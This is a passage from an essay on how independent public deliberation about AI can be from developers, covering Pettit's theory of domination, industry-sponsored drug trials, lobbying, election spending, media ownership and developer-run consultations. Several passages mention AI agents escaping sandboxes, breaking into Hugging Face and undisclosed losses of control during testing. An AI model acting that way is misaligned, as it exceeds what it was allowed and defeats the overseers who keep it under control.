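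Expertise is also separate from independence, and the two can conflict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on new drugs from committees made up mainly of outside specialists, many of whom have worked for drug companies. Congress passed a law that in effect kept members with financial conflicts off these committees. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that members' average expertise then fell sharply. The committees also voted for approval more often, an unintended effect.

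A forum can be independent and still include developers, who can testify, answer questions and correct mistakes about their systems. In September 2023, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives were due to advise US senators on AI behind closed doors. According to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren was willing to hear from the companies in public, but objected that this format gave senators no chance to ask the executives tough questions, as they could at a hearing.

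### Interfering and being able to interfere

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why a sponsor's power to interfere with a forum could matter even if the sponsor never uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner were reacting against the liberal idea that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

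Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, sets out Pettit's theory before attacking it. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he wants. Nobody interferes with this slave, but Pettit does not count him as free, because he acts only with his master's permission. In Pettit's terms, a person is dominated if someone else has a power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power, however unlikely it is to be used. Only an outside check can remove the domination, because the master could abandon his goodwill or moral principles.

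Someone can also interfere without dominating. Simpson describes a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, agreeing with her that she will return it only 24 hours after he asks. She restricts what he can do but does not dominate him, because the restriction is on his terms. Similarly, members of an assembly could let a developer black out details that would help someone build a weapon, as long as a specialist they choose can inspect the deletions and they can withdraw the permission.

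Simpson objects to Pettit's theory of freedom with the example of a slave who has three benevolent masters. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he does what he wants only as long as no two masters turn on him. Everyone lives among people who could combine against them, so on Pettit's theory nobody could ever be free.

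Simpson's objection to Pettit shows that a forum's independence cannot mean that nobody has power over it, since its funder, its staff and a ministry could always wreck it together. A defender of Pettit could reply that domination requires a single agent who would succeed if everyone else's choices stayed the same, but Simpson, who takes this test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, argues that it does not save the theory. An organiser can still use the test to ask whether any one developer could change the budget, the question or the witness list if everyone else carried on as before. Developers that already coordinate through a trade association should count as one agent.

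### The argument from control of inputs

Pettit's theory explains what might be wrong with a sponsor's power even if the forum reaches the conclusion it would have reached anyway. People who read a forum's report have a more practical concern, which is how much they can learn from it. The case for independence from developers can be put as an argument about evidence:

1. Whoever controls an input to a forum can shift its result without arguing for it.
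2. Developers gain or lose by the result.
3. Outsiders cannot detect the shift.
4. A forum whose inputs developers control is therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks.

The words "without arguing for it" matter in the first premise. If a developer's witness persuades the members in open session, with critics present to reply, the result still shows what people think after hearing both sides, unless the developer chose the critics.

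Suppose, for illustration, that an independent assembly would approve a developer's plan 80% of the time if an informed public would favour it, and 20% of the time if an informed public would oppose it. Approval is then four times as likely when the public would favour the plan, so it gives outsiders good evidence of informed public support. Now suppose that the developer picks the witnesses, and that this raises the two figures to 95% and 60%. Approval is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the public would favour the plan, so it is weak evidence.

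On the same numbers, a rejection is stronger evidence of public opposition if the assembly heard the developer's witnesses. An independent assembly is four times as likely to reject the plan when the public would oppose it as when it would not (80% against 20%). An assembly that hears the developer's witnesses is eight times as likely to do so (40% against 5%). The argument is therefore a reason to discount only results that suit whoever controls the inputs. It also does not settle whether the plan is good, since a steered assembly can be right by luck.

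The first and third premises need evidence. The second needs little defence, because a waiting period would delay a developer's products, and a costly testing rule might hurt its smaller rivals more than the developer.

### Sponsorship in medicine

Drug companies pay for many of the studies that test their own products, and researchers have spent decades measuring the consequences. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with those funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

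Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often.

A careful reader could easily have missed the bias. Cochrane's reviewers looked for the usual signs of a badly run study, such as faults in how patients were assigned to treatments or followed up, and found no difference between sponsored studies and the others. Sponsored studies more often did well on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something the standard checks do not catch. This supports the third premise as well as the first.

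The Cochrane review's searches end in 2015. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for overall conclusions. Only four papers dealt with harms, and their combined result was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship makes a difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. All of these trials had some industry money, so the figures cannot show how fully independent trials would have turned out.

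Comparisons like these could also have an innocent explanation, since companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by examining cases in which different sponsors had tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the maker was not involved.

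Oostrom found that companies tend to test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, so selection explains part of the raw association. But most of the 49% gap arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. She found no sign that they had favoured their drugs in the dose, length of trial or choice of patients, though they may have done so in ways she could not observe. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

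### How far the comparison carries

These effects are no guide to the size of any effect on public forums. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that reports of trials usually declare who paid, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool. No such collection exists of AI assemblies run on the same question under different sponsors. Trials of antidepressants also share standard measures of whether patients improve, but the only way to find out what an informed public thinks is to hold another forum.

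The mechanism behind the bias carries over better to forums. A developer that holds five consultations and publicises only the two that went well does much the same as Oostrom's sponsors, without falsifying anything. Forum organisers also follow fewer fixed procedures than medical researchers, so they have more room to steer the wording of a question or the choice of witnesses. But forum members can notice a one-sided witness list and complain.

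The FDA's advisory committees are a closer comparison, because their members hear evidence, discuss it and vote. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed the votes and financial interests of 1,379 members. Those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favour. Members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had about five times the odds of doing so.

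Cooper and Riskind, by contrast, found only a weak link between conflicts of interest, as the FDA narrowly defines them, and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, conflicts were associated with votes against approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better. The medical evidence is therefore stronger on sponsors who control what gets studied and published than on judges with private ties. This suggests that a forum on AI should worry more about who supplies the evidence than about whether one member used to work for Google.

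### A sponsor who never interferes

If a developer paid for an assembly every year and never interfered, Pettit would compare the developer to the British Parliament of the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Pettit told the online magazine Persuasion that this declaration was one of the colonists' great complaints.

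The argument from control of inputs is weaker against this sponsor. If outsiders could verify that the sponsor had not interfered with the assembly, they would have no reason to discount the results, but in practice they cannot. Organisers who hope for funding next year have a reason to avoid subjects that would annoy the sponsor, and this avoidance leaves no record. The sponsor could solve much of this problem by paying several years' costs in advance into a trust that it does not control.

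Funding an oversight body in advance protects only its budget. Facebook, now Meta, set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on its content decisions, and the board's funding eventually passed $200 million. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting or warning the board. Stanger's explanation is that a company that creates its own supervisory body can also limit that body's remit and end its work. The board was well funded but did not control its agenda or its effect.

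### An independent assembly that lacks the facts

An assembly could pass every test of independence on money, convening and staff and still know very little. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the best evidence was in OpenAI's logs. An assembly meeting that month without access to those logs would have had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. OpenAI would have controlled the best evidence without interfering with the assembly itself.

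Sometimes nobody has the facts, for example about the agents' actions that left no record. Members are then badly informed but still independent. They can recommend that developers keep fuller logs, or oppose a release until someone can answer their questions.

Missing facts matter because people change their minds. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 citizens by a text-message lottery to discuss online scams that used faked videos. Stanger reports that many of them at first wanted to force platforms to disclose how their algorithms work, but that support for this fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the trade-offs. If someone had kept those trade-offs from them, the ministry would have received different advice.

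Academics could fill some of the gaps, but Stanger points out that leading universities increasingly depend on developers for computing power. She calls this a conflict of position. A professor may have nothing personal to gain, but a university that needs a developer for its work is badly placed to write rules for that developer.

### A charity with firm views on AI risk

If a charity convinced that AI could kill everyone pays for the assembly and picks the experts, the forum is independent of developers, but an interested party still controls it. The charity doesn't profit from the result, but it wants a particular one and can influence the outcome as easily as a developer could. Outsiders should discount this assembly's call for a pause, just as they would discount a developer's assembly that opposed one. If the charity instead pays in advance and lets sceptics choose half the experts,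 outsiders should discount the result only slightly.

The charity can control fewer of the inputs than the developer can, though, because it has no logs to withhold and does not make the systems under discussion.

Independence can also depend on who funds the organizations that participants belong to. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, who are supposed to speak for the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. In 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. In 11%, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review, and the representatives often had not disclosed the connection at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether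 these ties changed any votes, but their figures show that public representatives can have indirect financial ties to industry even when no company pays them.

### Rival developers and other interested parties

Some people think competition among developers limits bias in a forum. Senator Mike Rounds defended the 2023 Senate meeting by saying the participants were rivals with differing views. Pham-Kanter's study gives this view some support. Committee members with ties to both the drug's maker and its competitors were no more likely to favour the maker than members with no ties.

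Oostrom's results suggest the opposite. She found a larger sponsorship effect when she compared trials funded by rival companies, as one would expect if each company pushed results in its own favor. In ProMarket, she described two studies of the antidepressants sertraline and venlafaxine. The maker of sertraline found the two drugs equally effective but preferred its own for its milder side effects, while the makers of venlafaxine found theirs significantly more effective. A doctor who read both studies would at least know that the matter was in dispute, while a doctor who read only one would be misled in a direction that depended on which study it was.

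Rivalry also helps only where rivals disagree. Companies that release their models openly and companies that do not will gladly point out weaknesses in each other's arguments. They have less reason to argue about whether developers should pay for damage their agents cause, since all of them would have to pay. Senator Josh Hawley made a similar point about the 2023 meeting when he said technology companies want to shape regulation to their own benefit.

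The other common objection is that governments and campaigners have interests too. They do, and the argument from control of inputs also applies to them. California's budget has gained from AI investment, and a campaign group may need alarming news to raise money. Governments can also keep evidence from the public. Stanger writes that a US order of June 2026 set up voluntary early government access to new models, and that officials sent the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies and do not plan to publish them. An assembly that ended its dependence on developers by moving into a ministry might therefore learn no more than before.

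Voters can remove a government, which is the kind of outside check Pettit requires, while people who own no shares in a developer have no vote on who runs it. But elections are too infrequent to protect a forum that lasts a few weekends. It is safer to divide control of the forum's inputs, such as funding and witnesses, among parties that want different things. For example, a ministry might pay for the forum while developers and their critics each name half the witnesses. These parties could still combine, like Simpson's three masters, but each would first have to win over an opponent.

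## How commercial interests come to dominate the debate

Dividing control of a forum among opponents works only if the opponents have similar resources. Developers have more money, staff and information than most of the people who disagree with them, and they can use all three to influence a debate long before a forum meets.

### Capture and ordinary advocacy

Capture is the steering of a public process towards the interests of those it should scrutinise. The best-known theory of it comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps new competitors out. Later writers also used the term for cases where firms weaken rules or prevent their enforcement.

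In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues treat a policy as the result of regulatory capture only if industry influence on policymakers caused it to go against the public interest. This excludes bad laws that legislators wrote without industry's help and good laws that companies lobbied for. Wei and colleagues think some industry participation is desirable because regulators need companies' technical knowledge.

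The first condition is hard to apply to AI. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. People who rank innovation and safety differently will also disagree about whether a weak law is a result of regulatory capture or a sensible policy.

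In a public forum, it is easier to tell advocacy from capture by looking at how the influence works. Advocacy gives reasons to people who can hear the other side and say no. Capture changes the conditions of the debate, such as who takes part, what they know, which question they consider, or what happens to them if they give an unwelcome answer. A developer that tells a hearing that a 60-day waiting period would lose it customers is advocating. If it also paid for the only research the committee has read and offered the committee's chief of staff a job, it is steering the process, even if the waiting period is a bad idea. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company can make a fair argument so often, and through so many people, that nobody hears the reply.

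### Two attempts to map the channels

Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

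| Channel | What it covers | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence on research through funding, posts and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
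| Status | Deference to engineers and well-known executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how many decisions it changed. The sample was small and not random. The interviews also took place before the large AI election committees existed, so donations would probably rank higher today. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence.

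In a 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in news reports. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The results depended heavily on how they chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the team's own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

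Birhane and colleagues also count a company's disregard for existing law, such as copyright, as a mechanism of capture. Breaking a law is different from influencing the people who write it, so their total overstates capture in the narrower sense. They call capture an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure its extent.

### Lobbying

Lobbyists influence legislators mainly by being present with facts and arguments whenever a bill comes up. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that elected officials more or less have to meet with lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

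The chipmaker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These sums total $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting differences, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two do not. The three companies spent 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

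Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Over the same months, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarised a Financial Times report.

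The industry has far more lobbyists than its critics do. Industry hired 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues.

These figures measure lobbying effort, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that declared spending cannot show that a company changed any decision, and that a filing that lists a bill does not show whether the company supported it. Spending may also have risen because there was more to lobby about. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

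Not all of the money spent on the 2026 elections went toward opposing AI regulation and accountability, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### Election spending

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that AI donors copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. A super PAC builds up a large fund, spends heavily against a few candidates who want rules the donors oppose, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. The threat can also influence legislators the super PAC never attacks. After watching a colleague lose, a legislator may soften a bill without anyone outside the office knowing why.

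Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants a single, light federal framework that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Public First wants tighter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to the non-profit that heads the network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. This condition has limited force because the $20 million can pay for the group's other work, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

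The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected, of those it backed | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

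Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June although his supporters had nearly twice as much to spend. His defeat served as a warning to others, but it also hurt the winners, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

Leading the Future's high success rate is poor evidence of its power, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future put more than $4.1 million behind a Republican senator who lost. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and *Dems made Big Tech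 a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats winning by running against the industry.

Those in the industry who opposed regulation therefore faced a well-funded rival and unsympathetic voters. But blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto, so a few senators grateful for the industry opponents' support can be enough to stop it.

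Treating the two networks as a fair debate is also a problem. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI that rely largely on technology money. Neither exists to help a candidate who wants to stop frontier development altogether. Voters also cannot see who all the backers are. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the total that Public First's parent organisation claims, but Citation Needed notes that its donors other than Anthropic are not public. Leading the Future has a similar non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

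### Control of information

A developer can affect a debate by withholding what it knows. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers kept the contents of their training data secret. The interviewees also said that companies told officials about responsible uses of AI to suggest that no new rules were needed.

Developers have also restricted what former staff may say. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Such a promise harms a forum more than a missing document does, because it silences the people who best know which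 documents to request.

Selective publication works much as it does in drug research. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI had made public only about a third of its losses of control during testing.

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox might help someone repeat the attack, and rivals could use details of a company's training methods. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is keeping something secret for these reasons or using them as an excuse. If outsiders judge developers by the number of incidents they disclose, the most candid company looks the most dangerous, which gives developers another reason to withhold information.

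### Money for research and civil society

A company that funds research can find and support researchers who already agree with it instead of trying to change anyone's opinion, a former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues in an interview. With an endowed post, a seat on an advisory board and money for students, those researchers publish more and get more invitations to advise governments. Even if all of them are sincere, this shifts the balance of expert opinion that policymakers hear.

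In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. A larger team that included Mohamed Abdalla reported in 2023 that industry's presence among authors in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, had grown by 180% between 2017 and 2022. This figure measures who employs authors, so it doesn't show whether the share of professors with industry grants has risen.

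Policy research has similar ties. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) examines how to make AI rules and standards compatible across countries. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, its webinars and a workshop, and two of the ten members of its advisory group worked for Microsoft. The report discloses these ties and states that its authors have no conflicts of interest. Its conclusions may be sound, but Google and Microsoft operate in many countries and would benefit from compatible rules, so a forum that used the report would also want to hear from someone without such backing.

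Sponsorship by large technology companies did not keep severe criticism of them out of two academic conferences on AI ethics. This is the best evidence against a strong version of the worry about capture. Birhane and colleagues name both conferences among those the companies sponsor, and they presented their own study of capture at one of them. Wei and colleagues presented theirs at the other. Sponsorship may still affect which projects get started, particularly those that need more computing power than a university can afford.

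Civil-society groups may also depend on developers for money. Anthropic's $20 million supports an organisation that argues for stricter rules, which would apply to Anthropic too. If that organisation nominated a witness as a critic of the industry, the forum's members should know that part of its money came from a developer.

### Staff who move between companies and government

Officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason not to annoy companies, and those who have taken one bring their contacts with them. Birhane and colleagues found ten such cases in the 100 articles they examined, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these, the officials still owned part of a company while in office.

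Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French government minister who had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He later helped found the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it. Another interviewee mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums.

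The experts disagreed about how much this matters. Some saw no serious problem in 2024, while others expected one once there were detailed rules to interpret, because companies would value the people who had written them. The order of events is not enough to show cause, since Microsoft might have received two seats anyway. Governments also need people who have built AI systems, most of whom have worked only in industry.

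Companies and their backers also pay for some technical staff in Congress. One former staff member told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to propose the most extreme rules. Technical staff might have talked those offices out of unworkable rules, or out of good rules that industry disliked.

### Legal pressure on critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several non-profits that had criticised it. It issued them as part of its court battle with Elon Musk over its change from a non-profit structure.

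One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California law requiring frontier developers to publish safety information. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company had reason to ask who was funding the group. Calvin said that Musk was not funding Encode.

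OpenAI could defend the question about Musk's money, since an opponent in court may well be financing public criticism. The request for messages about SB 53 is harder to explain this way because it concerned a bill before the state legislature. A group that expects its correspondence to reach the company it criticises will be more careful about whom it talks to.

A subpoena also costs its recipients money and takes weeks of work, whether or not a court later narrows it. OpenAI can absorb that burden far more easily than a charity with a handful of staff. Calvin responded by publicising the demand, which embarrassed the company and brought Encode support. To measure the effect of such subpoenas, researchers would most need to find any groups that kept quiet instead, but those are the groups they are least likely to find.

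### Ownership of media and payments to publishers

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a technology talk show that streams for three hours each weekday and is popular in Silicon Valley. OpenAI promised that the show would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. It placed the show in its strategy organisation under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media*, 2026). Lehane said that the contract guarantees editorial independence, according to KQ2, a local American broadcaster. He would not comment on a Financial Times report that put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

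The promise not to interfere leaves OpenAI with the power to do so. OpenAI owns the show, and the show's management answers to the executive in charge of the company's public affairs. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* adds that TBPN was to wind down its advertising business, which would leave it more dependent on its owner, and that its staff would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. The hosts could still invite OpenAI's harshest critics every week, but only as long as OpenAI allowed it.

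Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, thought the promise of independence was irrelevant because TBPN had never been likely to investigate OpenAI. If he is right, the public lost little scrutiny of OpenAI through the purchase. The purchase still gave OpenAI a place to decide which questions about AI people in the industry discuss each day. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often.

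Developers also pay publishers they do not own. OpenAI pays news organisations, including the Financial Times and News Corp, to use their articles, while The New York Times sued it in 2023 for using articles without permission. Both a licensing deal and a lawsuit give a publisher a financial interest in how it covers AI. Yet the Financial Times reported OpenAI's record lobbying and the price of TBPN, so a licensing deal does not necessarily stop a newspaper from printing news unwelcome to the developer.

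Journalists may favour industry even when nobody pays them to. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of The New York Times in which 67% of the people quoted represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society. Some of this imbalance is innocent, since an article about a new product will naturally quote its maker. But reporters also tended to present people from industry as experts and people from civil society as sceptics, which is harder to excuse.

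### Whether alarm serves developers

Critics accuse developers both of exaggerating the dangers of AI and of hiding them.

The first accusation has two versions. One is that AI companies spread fear to advertise how powerful their products are. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose on sceptics who suspected this, but takes no side. The other version applies Stigler's theory to AI. Frightened legislators act quickly, and because they know little about the technology, they take advice from those who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this advice comes mainly from dominant companies with an interest in the outcome. Rules passed in haste to protect the public can therefore end up favouring those companies.

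Such rules would help large developers. Suppose that audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company could sincerely support the law and still welcome the burden it put on the small one.

There is less evidence that companies use AI policy against competitors than the theory's popularity suggests. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on the subject, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. The theory is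 more convincing for laws that also cover smaller companies that adapt open models, since these companies can enter the market without paying for a frontier training run.

The second accusation is that commercial pressure makes developers play down risk. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that rules would be weak or absent. The researchers also noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In the news articles Birhane and colleagues studied, the most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). Leading the Future's spending, the late disclosures of agent breakouts and OpenAI's admitted gaps in monitoring are all consistent with this accusation.

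Developers' calls in 2026 for a slower pace count against the second accusation. A company that wanted people to feel safe would not have its chief executive write that AI agents might take over the internet within a year. The first accusation fits these calls better, but only partly. Amodei has asked for a law under which regulators could block his own company's releases, and Anthropic postponed training its next model without requiring anyone else to do the same. It is hard to see how that delay raises a rival's costs, though it might win Anthropic goodwill among officials, recruits and cautious customers.

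Whether a speed limit would favour the leading developers depends on how legislators write it. A limit on every developer would tend to keep the leaders ahead, while a limit on only the most capable models, like the waiting period Amodei has proposed, would slow the leaders and give the others time to catch up.

OpenAI's conduct fits neither accusation neatly. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development, while Brockman had given $25 million to a network that opposes strict rules. OpenAI also discussed with officials whether competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. Because that law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, companies would need such protection whether they wanted to slow down development or form a cartel.

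The two accusations are compatible because one is about general warnings and the other is about particular admissions. A developer risks little by saying that AI could one day be catastrophic, and the warning may make its product sound impressive. Admitting that its own agents broke into another company last week can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The same motive could therefore lead a developer to warn loudly about AI in general and be slow to admit particular incidents.

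The warnings can be true whatever the motives behind them. A company may profit from a justified fear, as smoke alarm makers do. The agents' attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what OpenAI stood to gain or lose by discussing it. Many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably hold shares whose value a slowdown could reduce.

Members of a forum can still weigh a developer's claims in light of its motives. An admission of a particular failure deserves the most weight, because it harms the developer's interests and others can often check it. A general warning deserves less, and members should look to independent researchers for the evidence behind it. An assurance that the developer's own product is safe deserves the least, because this is the claim the developer has most reason to make whether or not it is true.

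## Consultations convened or paid for by developers

Since 2022, several developers have also organised or joined exercises in which members of the public discuss how technology products should behave. A university or non-profit usually runs the discussions. The table lists the main exercises on AI.

| Exercise | Who convened it | Who set the question | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | OpenAI, which paid ten teams | OpenAI set the theme, and the teams chose their methods | The teams and people they recruited |
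| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | The two conveners | About 1,000 Americans |
| Community Forum on chatbots, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford University | Meta and its partners | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
| Community Forum on AI glasses, 2025 | Meta, with Stanford | Meta and Stanford | 319 Americans |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | Stanford and the companies | 503 people in India and the US |

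### OpenAI's grants and Anthropic's public constitution

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. The funded teams used methods ranging from deliberative polls to red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, according to the Odyssean Institute, which promotes a consultation process of its own. The teams could only advise. The institute objected that OpenAI had asked how AI could improve democracy rather than how to develop its own systems democratically. It also saw no connection between the experiments and OpenAI's decisions about releasing models.

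OpenAI's later work had a more visible effect. The company set up a team for public input in January 2024, and in August 2025 it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked possible answers to contested requests, and OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings largely matched the spec. OpenAI chose which of the differences to act on, revising some passages and leaving others unchanged.

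Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a second constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list, though the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic found that the experimental model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did about as well on language and mathematics. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

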